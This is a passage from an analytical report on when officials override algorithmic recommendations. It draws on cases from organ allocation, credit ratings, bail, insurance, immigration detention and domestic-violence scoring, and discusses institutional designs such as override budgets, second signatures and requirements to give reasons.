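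In January 2026, OPTN's working group presented its proposals to the board (OPTN, 2026). A kidney would enter a fast track once it met set thresholds, and hospitals would then have limited time to decide whether to accept it. Several hospitals could consider it at once, but if more than one accepted, it would go to the patient ranked highest on the match run. Every valid offer would be electronic, time-stamped and tied to a named patient. The group also wanted routine audits, and mentoring for procurement organisations.

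OPTN (2026) reported that by April, early data showed less allocation out of sequence than in 2025, although parts of the work were on hold until OPTN's computer systems could support them. Some of the fall may reflect a change in record-keeping. HRSA (2025) had predicted that organisations would change their practice under scrutiny, and had asked OPTN to watch for rule-breaking that falls outside the official definition. The fall also allows a better test of whether skipping patients on the list saves organs. If it does, discards should have risen most at the organisations that reduced skipping most, compared with others that had similar donors.

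Lung allocation had apparently improved the most, yet the board changed the lung ranking by emergency action. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) objected that the problem had "largely resolved itself" and that the change seemed to override the unanimous advice of OPTN's own lung committee. In June 2026 the public dashboard still could not show results by organ (OPTN, 2026), so outsiders could not easily check whether the change had helped.

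The draft policy defining an offer is the furthest along. OPTN (2026) scheduled a presentation of it for 20 August, to prepare for a vote on sending it out for public comment in September. The incentives may also change. In January 2026, the Medicare agency proposed a new rule for certifying procurement organisations. Vitek (2026), in *The OPO Rule and Your Hospital's Business Model*, expected the agency to finalise it late in the year.

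### A list that changes as information arrives

Ashlagi and Roth propose an adaptive list. The match run now ranks patients once, before the first offer. Under their proposal, the system would choose the next patient after each refusal, using everything known about the organ by then, including its biopsy results and cold time. A coordinator would always call the patient chosen next, so there would be no fixed order to depart from.

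Refusals could give the allocation system a lot of information about a kidney. A hospital that turns down a kidney for several patients at once probably considers the kidney poor, but if it refuses for only one patient, the kidney may be fine. In research that Ashlagi and Roth cite, a single-patient refusal before recovery was associated with a lower rate of non-use, 12% instead of 28%, perhaps because surgeons had already decided that the kidney would suit somebody.

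Suppose a kidney has a KDPI of 15, so young patients come first, and three hospitals each refuse it for several patients before surgeons remove it from the donor. Kidneys refused like this have turned out to be about as hard to place as kidneys with a KDPI of 61 to 85. An adaptive list could immediately re-rank patients on that basis, moving up older patients who would want the kidney. Under the present system, the coordinator would keep calling young patients' doctors or start skipping patients on the list.

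Once the system has identified a difficult kidney, it could speed up placement by offering the kidney to several patients at once, although surgeons would then spend time assessing organs that went to someone else. It could also contact a group of hospitals and give the kidney to the highest-priority patient among those that accept, much as in the January 2026 proposals. Britain's fast track does this with all the country's hospitals after a few refusals, but Britain has only 12, so the United States would need to contact only some of its hospitals at a time. Hospitals could help by naming patients who are ready to accept a mediocre kidney at short notice.

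Patients could still lose their place under the adaptive list. A young patient ranked tenth on the original list might drop to 300th after a bad biopsy and miss the kidney, just as she would if a coordinator had skipped her. But a published rule would have moved her, for a reason that applied to every patient in the same position, and researchers could test whether the rule saved organs.

If the list always offered difficult kidneys first to the hospital most likely to accept them, they would go to the hospitals that already get most of them, which could reproduce the disparities between patients. Ashlagi and Roth reject that approach, but they also don't want the system to make a string of offers to hospitals that are almost certain to refuse. How far the list should favour hospitals that are likely to accept is a policy choice, and they suggest running experiments in different regions to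 inform it.

Hospitals might also learn to manipulate the list. If a good kidney counts as "difficult" after several refusals, a hospital whose patients are low on the original list could gain by refusing it early and accepting it later. The designers would have to watch for hospitals that often do this.

An adaptive list needs reliable records of when each offer went out, how the hospital answered and how long the organ had been cold. Current records are unreliable on all three, which is the biggest practical obstacle. OPTN's draft definition of an offer would supply some of this information by requiring electronic, time-stamped offers.

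## Pressure on the person who decides

A coordinator may skip patients on the organ list because regulators grade her organisation on its number of transplants, even if she takes no bribes and favours no hospital. Pressure can cause bad overrides and prevent good ones. It can also change the tool itself, because someone with enough power can make it recommend what they want without anyone having to override it.

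### Clients who wanted a better rating

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans and bonds into securities called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and sold them in slices. Investors in the top slice had first claim on payments, so that slice could earn the safest rating, AAA, even if many of the underlying loans were risky. Rating agencies calculated how large the AAA slice could be with a model that estimated losses from loan defaults, which was not AI in today's sense. An agency could then depart from the model's figure.

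Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs and found that a top agency frequently allowed a larger AAA slice than its main model did. The working paper, Griffin and Tang (2009), reports that the agency adjusted the slice upwards in 84% of cases and that the average adjustment added AAA securities worth 12.1% of the CDO. For the fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA slices under the model, the agency raised the slice from 42.6% to 69.4%. For the fifth with the largest, it made almost no change.

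Griffin and Tang checked factors that the model left out, such as the skill of a CDO's manager or the value of its insurance, and found that they did not explain the analysts' adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades later, which suggests that the analysts were not correcting the model's mistakes.

The agencies had a reason to please the banks. A sale often depended on getting particular ratings, and a bank that disagreed with an agency could pay a small fee and try another. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013) found that agencies adjusted their results upwards when a competitor used more lenient assumptions. In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two departments of one agency that had different financial incentives. The department that issued ratings made more favourable assumptions than the one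 that monitored CDOs afterwards, and the CDOs it treated more favourably were more likely to be downgraded. Ignorance does not explain the favourable assumptions well, because colleagues in the same agency had reached less favourable conclusions.

None of this evidence shows that a client ordered an analyst to raise a rating. The president of Standard & Poor's told Congress that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had found no evidence that the agency compromised its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang acknowledge that the commission's examination of over two million emails turned up only a few embarrassing ones. But an analyst who knows that the client can leave can feel pressure to raise a rating without a written order.

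### A minister with her own list

In Australia, the pressure came from a minister's office. Sport Australia, a government agency, had people score clubs' applications for a A$100 million sports grants programme without using AI. The minister, Bridget McKenzie, awarded the grants before the 2019 election. In 2020, the Australian National Audit Office reported that her office had run its own parallel assessment, which considered whether a project was in a marginal electorate or one that the governing coalition hoped to win. Of the projects she approved, 41% in the first round and 73% in the third were not on Sport Australia's recommended list.

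The auditors concluded that applicants in those electorates had won more grants than they would have on merit. The head of the prime minister's department reviewed the programme and disagreed that politics had been the main factor. A minister may have good reasons to depart from merit scores, such as spreading money across regions, but those do not explain why her office tracked which electorates were marginal.

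The minister made the final choice, so the scores could not protect the better applicants, but auditors could use them to measure how far she departed from the ranking. If Sport Australia had sent her the eligible applications unranked, the auditors would have had much more trouble showing that she had passed over stronger ones.

### Following the recommendation to avoid blame

Albright's evidence that judges may follow a recommendation to avoid blame comes from bail decisions in Kentucky. The state's formula added up points from twelve yes-or-no questions and sorted defendants into low, moderate and high risk. Court staff phoned the judge with details of the case, which could include the risk level. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for all low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The formula stayed the same, so judges received a new recommendation based on a prediction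 they could already ask for.

About 90% of cases qualified for the recommendation, but before the law, judges released only 32% of all defendants without money bail. After the law, that rate rose by about 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. The prediction itself may have caused some of the increase, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level. Albright estimates that judges were already doing so in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright finds that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points for defendants near the cut-off. This is a 30 to 40% increase, since only 16% of defendants just above the cut-off got lenient bail.

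Another test looked at people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. A judge learns nothing from hearing that such a person is low risk, but the share given lenient bail still rose from 66% to about 81%.

Albright explains the change by arguing that the law reduced the blame judges face for a visible mistake. Suppose a defendant has a 10% chance of committing misconduct if released, and the judge would receive 100 units of blame if he did. Her expected blame for releasing him is 10 units. If requiring money bail is as bad for her, on average, as 6 units of blame, she requires it. If a recommendation to release him halves the blame, her expected blame falls to 5 units and she releases him, although her view of his risk has not changed. In an interview for McKay's *Who decides?* (2025), Albright said that some of the blame for a lenient choice may now go to the legislature.

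The data fit this explanation but do not prove it. Judges might also have followed the recommendation because they thought they should respect the legislature's wishes. They are less likely to have followed it to save effort, since a judge could override it by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", over the phone.

The recommendation may also have given some judges more protection than others. In the 2024 version of Albright's paper, it raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the law, Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk had received lenient bail at similar rates. Most of the difference arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. They may have expected less political cover in racially mixed areas. However, the link between a judge's response and the share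 of Black defendants was no longer statistically significant after controlling for whether the county was rural, so other differences between urban and rural counties could explain it. The 2025 version omits this analysis.

Fear of blame can also keep an official from making a good override. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill. Part of the criticism was that the bail did not fit the risk assessment. An official who sees this may decide never to be more lenient than the formula, even when she has relevant information that it leaves out.

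### Targets for staying close to a prediction

An employer can discourage overrides more directly by measuring them. In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued the American insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital. The complaint draws on reporting by the news site STAT, which found that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%, which is less than five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days. The families also allege that the company disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the predictions.

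UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The company says the tool is a guide to what care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions are based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

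If the allegations are true, a caseworker's freedom to override depends on whether the target limits each patient's stay or her average across patients. A limit on each stay would leave almost no room to respond to an infection or a fall. With a limit on her average, she could keep one patient for an extra ten days, but she would have to take those days from other patients. Either way, she could have full formal authority to override and still expect to be punished for using it. Her low override rate would then look like the rubber-stamping that sceptics of human review describe, even if she had noticed every mistake.

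The complaint also claims that patients won more than 90% of appeals against the refusals. This suggests that staff were letting serious errors through, or that reviewers on appeal saw evidence that the staff had not. The error rate among all refusals could be lower, because very few patients appealed, and those with the strongest cases may have been the most likely to appeal.

### Changing what the tool can recommend

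US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a scoring system called the Risk Classification Assessment to help decide whether to detain migrants while their cases are pending. It rates how dangerous they are and how likely they are to abscond. Originally, it either recommended detention, bond or release, or left the decision to a supervisor. Officers could object to a recommendation, and supervisors could override it.

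The first pressure on ICE's risk assessment tool came from the officers using it. *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) reports that the Obama administration hoped the tool would nudge officers towards less detention, but officers resisted, especially when it rated someone as low risk. ICE used 19 versions between 2012 and 2016, and policymakers edited the tool to reduce objections.

Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, obtained the scoring rules after years of requests and litigation. They found that ICE had changed the scores for some offences and the thresholds between risk levels, so that characteristics once rated as low danger were now rated as moderate. ICE also narrowed the group of people the tool would recommend for release or bond, and left more of those decisions to supervisors. Objections fell partly because these changes brought the tool closer to what officers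 already wanted. A manager looking only at the override rate could have mistaken the fall for growing trust in a better tool.

ICE's risk assessment tool later stopped recommending bond in about February 2015 and release in about June 2017, according to a court declaration filed by NYCLU (2020), a civil liberties group. ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* reports that the Department of Homeland Security said it made the 2017 change to match an executive order by President Trump. The order called for an end to "catch and release", the practice of letting migrants go while their cases are pending.

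*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compares decisions just before and after ICE removed the release option from its risk assessment tool in 2017. The share of people released fell from around 10% to around 5%. The tool began recommending detention in more than nine out of ten cases, and officers became only slightly more likely to depart from its recommendation. When officers ordered a release, supervisors became more likely to overrule them. ICE changed the tool's flight-risk scores at the same time, so Hausman cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

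The tool could still refer a case to a supervisor, though it did so two-thirds less often than before, so The Intercept (2020) slightly overstated the change when it called the software "rigged to provide only one solution: detention". A government is entitled to adopt a stricter detention policy, and ICE could have ordered its officers to release fewer people. The problem was that the policy appeared as an assessment of individual risk. Evans and Koulish found that migrants, their lawyers and the immigration judges who reviewed detention could not see the tool's results, so they could not challenge a result that reflected policy more than risk.

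Removing an option from a tool also changes which decisions count as overrides. HSToday reports that in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, ICE released about 3% of the people its tool had recommended detaining. Government inspectors sampled 266 of those releases and found that 71% lacked a sufficient justification. Asking officers to explain such decisions is reasonable, but if a tool never recommends release, an officer who detains a harmless person is not overriding it, and a review of overrides will cover only lenient decisions.

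The rating agency also had a less visible way to favour its clients. Griffin and Tang found in a working paper that, before April 2007, more than nine in ten AAA slices met only the agency's default standard for AA, the next grade down. This looser standard added about 2.7% of the CDO to the average AAA slice, compared with 12.1% from adjusting the model's results. But it applied to nearly every CDO, so anyone who looked only for departures from the model in individual cases would have missed it.

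### When a recommendation protects an honest official

Suppose a manager wants the benefits officer to refuse more advances, but the model recommends approving a claimant's request. The officer can point to the recommendation and ask the manager to put the instruction to refuse in writing. The manager might well back down, because the record would show who wanted the refusal.

This works only if the manager cannot change the model's settings. A manager who can lower the score at which the model flags a request doesn't need to ask the officer to refuse it. The request will arrive with a recommendation to refuse, and this protects the manager instead of the officer, because the manager can say that the officer followed the normal process.

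The most important difference between Kentucky and ICE is who controlled the settings. In both cases, people with authority used a recommendation to change how many people were detained, and Kentucky's cut-off was as much a policy choice as ICE's changes. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching judges' existing practice would have recommended leniency only for scores below 4, whereas the state chose scores below 14. But the legislature made that choice in a public law, so voters who disliked the result knew whom to blame, and a local politician who wanted a particular defendant held could not quietly edit the formula.

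Publishing the settings helps for the same reason, but it is not enough if a superior can ignore the result, as the Australian minister could. An outsider must also be able to compare the recommendations with the decisions. Australia's auditors could do this only after the government had awarded the grants.

An official's independence matters too. Kentucky's judges are elected and do not answer to the legislature for individual bail decisions. Even after the law, they gave lenient bail in only about 46% of the cases where it was recommended, as we calculate from Albright's figures. ICE officers, who answer to their supervisors, overrode recommendations to release well over half the time before the 2017 change but almost never overrode recommendations to detain. Hausman suggests that their lack of independence may explain this. A recommendation to release is of little use to officers like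 these as protection against pressure to detain, unless somebody outside their chain of command controls what the tool recommends.

Even a well-protected recommendation shields the official who follows it from blame, whether it is right or wrong. A judge who releases a dangerous man because the formula recommended it is as protected as one who releases a harmless man. An organisation that also wants good overrides has to protect officials who depart from the recommendation for a sound reason. The Milwaukee prosecutor's critics would have made that harder.

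## Who may override, in which cases and for what reasons

An official with a sound reason to override the model is safer from blame if a rule already allows her to. The organisation can decide in advance who may override which recommendations, how often, and what they must explain. Each limit prevents some bad overrides and some good ones, and most also change what a dishonest official can sell.

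### Licensing people or licensing facts

An organisation could give the power to override only to people whose past overrides were mostly right. Skill persisted among the bail judges, so a good record partly predicts later performance, but it takes many overrides to establish one.

Suppose an officer makes ten overrides a month, and half of her overrides are right in the long run, which leaves the total number of errors unchanged. By luck alone, she will get at least six out of ten right in 38% of months. An office that licensed everyone who reached 60% in a month to override the model would license many officers like her. Over 100 overrides she would reach 60% only about 3% of the time, but making that many takes her ten months, and the office may have changed the model by then. Her refusals may never count towards her record because of the selective labels problem.

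The rule also shuts out new staff, who cannot build a record without making overrides. They could propose overrides to a licensed colleague, who would decide.

An office needs less data about each officer if it decides which facts justify an override, instead of which officers may make one. For example, any officer could clear a flag if the records behind it were wrong, or if a shared address turned out to be a hostel. The office can pool everyone's overrides to learn which facts are good reasons, so ten officers would together supply 100 cases in a month. But no list will include every good reason, so somebody more senior needs the power to approve overrides for reasons that aren't listed.

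### Separating the decision from the interview

An organisation can also separate the person who deals with the applicant from the person who decides. The benefits officer would phone the claimant and record what she learned, and a colleague who had never spoken to the claimant would decide whether to clear the flag. A claimant who wanted to buy a clearance would have to bribe the colleague as well, or get the officer to mislead the colleague. The Tunisian customs data give this some support, since traders evaded more tax when they had often worked with the same official.

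The drawback is that some information gets lost between the two people. In *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use* (2009), José Liberti and Atif Mian studied loan applications at a large bank in Argentina. When the person approving a loan was further above the person who had gathered the information in the hierarchy, the decision depended less on subjective assessments of the borrower and more on hard figures.

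Whether that loss matters depends on what the officer learned. A letter from the hostel is just as useful to the colleague. The officer's impression that the claimant sounded honest is less useful, but such impressions are often misleading anyway. Separation also leaves the first officer in control of the facts, as the German transplant doctors were, so the colleague needs some way to check those facts.

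### Overrides in one direction only

If one kind of error is much worse than the other, an organisation can allow overrides only in the safer direction. For example, a benefits office that thinks wrong refusals do much more harm than wrong payments might let any officer clear a request the model had flagged, but let no officer refuse one it had passed.

The kind of override allowed also affects which forms of corruption are possible. An officer who can only clear flags can still sell clearances, but she cannot threaten to refuse a sound request that the model has passed. If she can only refuse requests, she can make that threat but has no clearances to sell.

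Spain's police have allowed officers to raise, but not lower, the risk levels produced by VioGén, a scoring system for domestic violence. After a woman reports a violent partner or former partner, an officer fills in a questionnaire, and a formula gives the woman a risk level that determines how much protection she gets. The rule guards against the more serious error, since a woman given too little protection may be killed, whereas too much protection wastes police time.

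In practice, officers seldom used the power. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that they accepted the formula's level about 95% of the time. It also cited a judicial review of 98 women who were killed after the police had assessed them with VioGén. The system had rated 55 of them at low or negligible risk. These cases show that permission to raise a level is little help if officers do not notice which women need it. They do not show how well the formula ranks people, because a very large group with a low rate of killings can still account for many of them.

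Raising levels freely can also make the ranking less accurate, as happened when American probation officers did it. When police time is short, each person wrongly moved up takes attention from someone else.

A one-directional rule can also protect the institution more than the people it deals with. The Home Office, the British department responsible for immigration, uses an Electronic Monitoring Review Tool for people who wear GPS ankle tags while on immigration bail. Every three months, the tool recommends whether someone should keep the tag or move to a handheld tracking device. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a complaint by a London campaign group, describes how the Home Office checks caseworkers' decisions. According to the training materials, a second check produces only a feedback report if the caseworker keeps someone on the tag,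 but can send the case back for amendment if the caseworker moves them to the handheld device.

Caseworkers also have little room to be lenient. The tool computes a "harm score" that sets a minimum time on the ankle tag, and Privacy International argues that a caseworker who thinks the score is too high has no authority to shorten that time. The tool cannot recommend ending tracking altogether. The Home Office carried out 1,768 quarterly reviews between May and August 2023 and ended tracking in 0.9% of cases. That rate might be right if nearly everyone needed tracking, but a process that rechecks only lenient decisions is badly designed to check whether they did.

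Organisations can also use data on the accuracy of past overrides to decide which direction of override to allow more freely. In a 2009 study, Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues analysed more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four supply-chain companies where staff routinely adjusted the statistical software's predictions. Downward adjustments were much more likely to improve accuracy than upward ones, apparently because staff were too optimistic about sales. A company with that record could let staff lower forecasts freely but ask for evidence before they raised one. It would need to repeat the analysis from time to time, because this bias can disappear or reverse.

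### Cases where the model is unsure

Another approach is to reserve human judgment for cases in which the model's prediction is uncertain. Sargeant and colleagues compare two ways of doing this. In selective abstention, the system withholds an uncertain prediction and a person decides without it. In selective friction, the person sees the prediction with a warning that it is uncertain.

They measure uncertainty by entropy. If the model gives a claimant a probability p of being a fraudster, the entropy in bits is:

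H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The entropy of a yes-or-no prediction is highest, at 1 bit, when the model gives a probability of 50%. It falls to about 0.47 at 90% and to 0 when the model is certain. The office chooses a threshold and treats every case with entropy above it as uncertain.

Models tend to be less certain about groups that are scarce in their training data, so under selective abstention officers would decide these people's cases unaided more often. That can mean longer waits and more variation between officers. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be unlawful indirect discrimination under Britain's Equality Act 2010 unless the organisation can justify it. They consider warnings easier to defend, because everyone goes through the same process and the officer still sees the prediction. But a warning can also do harm, because a prejudiced officer may use the uncertainty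 of a favourable prediction as an excuse to refuse the claimant.

Both methods have a more basic limit, which is that a forecast can be confident because the model lacks the decisive fact. If an office allowed overrides only for forecasts between 30% and 70%, nobody could correct the 90% forecast for Professor Glotz, who had broken his leg. Officers can therefore reasonably use uncertainty to choose which cases to check most closely, but it is a poor basis for limiting which forecasts they may override.

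### A second signature

Many anti-corruption guidelines recommend the four-eyes principle, under which two people must approve a decision. In theory, a briber then has to pay both, and each risks losing their job. If each of two customs inspectors faces an expected penalty of $600, the smallest bribe that works rises from $600 for one inspector to $1,200 for both.

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested this with 192 participants in Munich. In each round, a participant playing a briber could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. The official could reject the bribe or accept it. If she accepted, she could do the briber a favour worth 16 units, which cost her 4 and the public 24, or keep the money without doing the favour. The same people played together for ten rounds.

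In some groups, two officials had to decide together. If they disagreed twice, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they still disagreed, the less corrupt option took effect, so one honest official could stop any deal.

Bribers got their favour 25% of the time when they faced one official, 42% when they faced two who split the bribe, and 47% when they faced two who each received the full amount. If two officials had each agreed independently at the single-official rate, bribers would have succeeded about 6% of the time.

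Schikora attributes the increase to pairs being better at making money. In a single round, an official earns most by taking the bribe and cheating the briber, but a briber who gets his favour is likely to pay again. Pairs were better at keeping this exchange going, and their messages suggest that arguments about profit crowded out concern for the public.

Results from other experiments differ. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared China and Germany and found that groups were more corrupt than individuals, both when paying bribes and when taking them. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) put the second person on the briber's side, which made no difference when people played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. This result is relevant to a company that makes two managers approve every payment,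 but it does not show whether two officials are harder to corrupt than one.

These experiments are a weak guide to real offices. Schikora's comparison rests on only 28 pairs of officials, the amounts were small, and nobody could report a corrupt partner. A real official who suggests to a colleague that they take a bribe risks her job if the colleague is honest. But the results undermine the assumption that a veto is enough, because the officials in Munich often chose not to use theirs.

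How the organisation chooses the second signatory probably matters more than having one. In *The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015), pairs of participants could earn money by lying together about die rolls. They lied most when both gained equally, and less when one person's pay did not depend on the lie. A second signatory should therefore have nothing to gain from the override, and ideally the first officer should not know in advance who it will be. Random selection from another office would achieve this, but it would cause delay and require someone to judge an unfamiliar case.

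A second signature may also fail to catch honest mistakes. Supervisors approved the American probation officers' overrides, including the mistaken ones. The supervisor usually works from the officer's account of the case, and each may assume the other has checked it.

### A budget of overrides

An override budget caps how many overrides an officer may use in a period. The organisation does not need to know which overrides are good, because the budget leaves it to the officer to save them for the cases that matter most. Pokharel and colleagues work out how she should use them to do as much good as possible.

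The simplest version has two cases and one override. The officer sees the first case and has to decide whether to use the override now or keep it for the second. If she keeps it, her expected gain is the average gain from an override across all cases. Suppose an override gains nothing in half of all cases and an average of 10 in the other half. Keeping it is then worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so she should use it on the first case if the gain there is more than 5, and otherwise wait.

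She should be choosier when more cases lie ahead. Suppose the gains, when there are any, are equally likely to be 8 or 12. With three cases left, keeping the override is worth 7.5, so she should still use it for a gain of 8. With four left, keeping it is worth 8.75, so she should wait for a gain of 12. A larger budget of overrides lowers the threshold, because each one is worth less.

In the main theoretical result, how often she should override depends on the shape of the distribution of gains, particularly whether a few cases offer far larger gains than the rest. Measuring every gain in pence instead of pounds changes none of her decisions, because it multiplies both the gains and the threshold by 100.

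In two hypothetical offices, half of the cases offer a gain from an override, and the average gain is 10. In the first office, gains are always 8 or 12. In the second, nine out of ten gains are worth 3 and the tenth is worth 73. If an officer has two cases and one override, the threshold for using it on the first case is 5 in both offices. An officer in the first office will use her override on the first case half of the time, and an officer in the second will do so 5% of the time. In simulations with 20 cases and five overrides, Pokharel and colleagues found that the ideal officer saved most of her overrides until late when large gains were rare, and used them at a nearly constant rate when gains were more alike.

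An officer who does not use her override budget may therefore be saving it for an emergency rather than accepting the AI's decisions without thinking. If her manager cuts next month's budget because she did not use this month's, she will learn to use it on trivial cases.

The team compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers there had no cap and received no computed recommendation. The researchers used a short decision tree to infer the usual placement rule from past decisions, then counted departures from it. These departures are disagreements with the inferred rule rather than overrides.

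Caseworkers departed from the usual rule in favour of whichever type of accommodation had space. The odds that a caseworker would send a household to emergency shelter instead of its predicted place in transitional housing were 19% lower when about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week. They were 16% higher when about six more than usual had left the shelters. Caseworkers also departed from the rule more on Mondays than on other weekdays, and more in October, when the federal financial year starts, than in most later months.

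This fits the idea that people ration their discretion, but it is weak evidence for the model. Anyone would send more households to transitional housing when it had more empty places. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that the Monday pattern could arise because difficult cases wait over the weekend. No one in St. Louis ran out of overrides, so we cannot tell from the data how a cap would affect the quality of decisions.

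Under a cap, an officer who uses her last override on the 28th cannot clear the flag of a claimant who moves into a hostel on the 29th. Even an officer who plans perfectly will treat identical claimants differently, because her threshold for overriding changes with the date and with how many overrides she has left. An office could let her use one of next month's overrides early or ask a manager for an extra one, but if managers always agree, the cap will soon stop limiting overrides.

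A cap on overrides also does little against a dishonest officer, who will use her allowance for the clients who pay most. In Madagascar, the customs reform cut the number of steered declarations far more than it cut the money lost. A cap could likewise cut the number of corrupt overrides far more than the losses, and honest officers would correct fewer errors for their claimants.

### Holding the average instead of counting overrides

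A cap on the number of overrides counts slight and extreme departures the same. *Selecting Applicants* (Frankel, 2021) analyses a hiring rule that limits their combined size instead. A firm can see applicants' test scores, and a manager also learns things from interviews that the firm cannot check. The firm lets her hire anyone she likes, provided that the average test score of her hires is high enough.

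Suppose a hiring manager has to hire ten people with an average score of at least 70. If she hires someone who scored 50, the other nine must average just over 72. If she hires two people who scored 50, the other eight must average 75. She can hire a low scorer who impressed her in the interview, but each one makes it harder to hire another. Hiring someone who scored 69 barely raises the average the others need.

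The rule is based on comparing applicants with different scores. If the weakest person hired among those who scored 80 is worse than the best person rejected among those who scored 60, the firm would gain by swapping them. Under the best policy, no such swap would help. Under some assumptions about how ability, scores and biases are distributed, a manager who can hire anyone she likes, as long as her hires have the right average score, will make the choices the firm wants, as far as her biases allow.

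A working paper, Frankel (2019), shows that the firm should demand a higher average test score among the people hired by a manager who is more biased or learns less from interviews. If the firm does not know which kind of manager it has, it can set a minimum and let her choose any average above it. Managers with little private information and little bias will choose to stay above the minimum. The minimum constrains those who know a lot and those who are very biased, because both want to depart from the test as far as they can. The firm therefore cannot tell a perceptive manager from a prejudiced one by the scores of the people she hires, and has to wait to see how those people perform.

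Frankel derives this result from a theoretical model and does not test it in a real firm. The model assumes that the manager chooses from a very large number of applicants and hires a fixed share of them. It also assumes that she learns from interviews without effort, but a real manager who expects to follow the test may not bother to interview carefully.

The rule still permits favouritism, though it limits the damage. A manager can hire a cousin who scored 50 if she also hires someone who scored 90. The firm's average does not fall, but an applicant with 70 who would otherwise have got the job loses it to the cousin. For the same reason, the rule is unsuitable for benefits or bail. A claimant is entitled to an advance on the facts of her own case, and an officer should not refuse her on the ground that he has already helped too many people with high risk scores.

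### Reasons for departing and reasons for agreeing

Requiring a reason makes each override take a little more effort. *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000), by Paul Goodwin, is about people who adjust statistical sales forecasts. They may know about a special event, such as a promotion, that the forecast leaves out. But earlier research had found that people also changed reliable forecasts unnecessarily. In Goodwin's experiment, people made fewer harmful changes when they had to ask explicitly to change the forecast and give a reason.

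People who must give a reason for an override may notice that they have none, or decide that a small adjustment is not worth the trouble. Skipping small adjustments would often be a good thing. In the four supply-chain companies, large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, but small ones often reduced it.

The Home Office applies a similar requirement in immigration enforcement. Its Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool (IPIC) uses "business rules" to recommend action against people without immigration status, which can include detaining or removing them. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) lists it among the tools the government is trying out or using. Privacy International obtained documents showing that officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. Under several of the rules, officials also have longer to reverse a rejection than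 an acceptance.

The Home Office's evaluation found an "increased accepted rate" compared with the previous system, according to Privacy International. The evaluation also found that officials too often chose "not listed" as their reason for rejecting a recommendation. The higher acceptance rate could mean that the tool made better recommendations, but the published documents are too heavily redacted to tell. The Home Office maintains that a person reviews every recommendation.

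Some Chinese courts have gone further. Their software compares a judge's draft decision with earlier judgments in similar cases and warns the judge if the proposed sentence is unusual. Some systems also alert the judge's superiors. The *South China Morning Post* reported in 2022 that a judge who rejected the system's recommendation had to explain why in writing. Such warnings can expose bribery, since a sentence obtained with a bribe is likely to be unusually light. But they also make an honest judge answer to her superiors when she is the first to notice a good reason for leniency, while a judge who repeats an old mistake gets no warning.

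A little algebra shows how one-sided reasons produce deference. Let q be the probability, in the officer's own view, that the recommendation is wrong. Let v be how much she cares about getting the case right, and c the effort of writing a reason. Overriding is worth it to her when qv − c is greater than (1 − q)v, which means:

q > 1/2 + c / (2v)

If writing a reason takes the officer no effort, she overrides whenever she thinks the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If the effort (c) is 40% of the value she places on a correct decision (v), she overrides only when she is more than 70% sure the recommendation is wrong. She therefore knowingly accepts recommendations that she thinks have between a 50% and a 70% chance of being wrong. A tired officer with a long queue has a larger c, and an officer who has stopped caring has a smaller v, so both will defer more.

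Whether this is a problem depends on how good her judgment is. If she is overconfident, and only half of the recommendations she feels 70% sure are wrong turn out to be wrong, the extra effort moves her threshold to about the right place. That may be what happened in Goodwin's experiment. If she judges the probabilities correctly, or already trusts the tool too much, the same requirement makes her decisions worse. A one-sided duty therefore suits an organisation whose staff override too often, but it is a poor choice for immigration detention, where accepting a wrong recommendation can deprive someone of their liberty.

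A two-sided duty would make the officer explain every decision, whether she agreed with the model or not. Agreeing and overriding would then take the same effort, so her threshold would return to 50%. But an officer who handles 200 recommendations a month, overrides 10 and spends five minutes on each reason needs 50 minutes a month under a one-sided duty and nearly 17 hours under a two-sided one. She would probably start pasting in the same sentence whenever she agreed, and overriding would again take more effort than agreeing.

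Asking for reasons in a random tenth of the cases where she accepts the recommendation would save most of that time. But if she does not know in advance which cases the office will choose, accepting would still take her only a tenth as much effort, on average, as overriding. In the example, her threshold would fall only from 70% to 68%.

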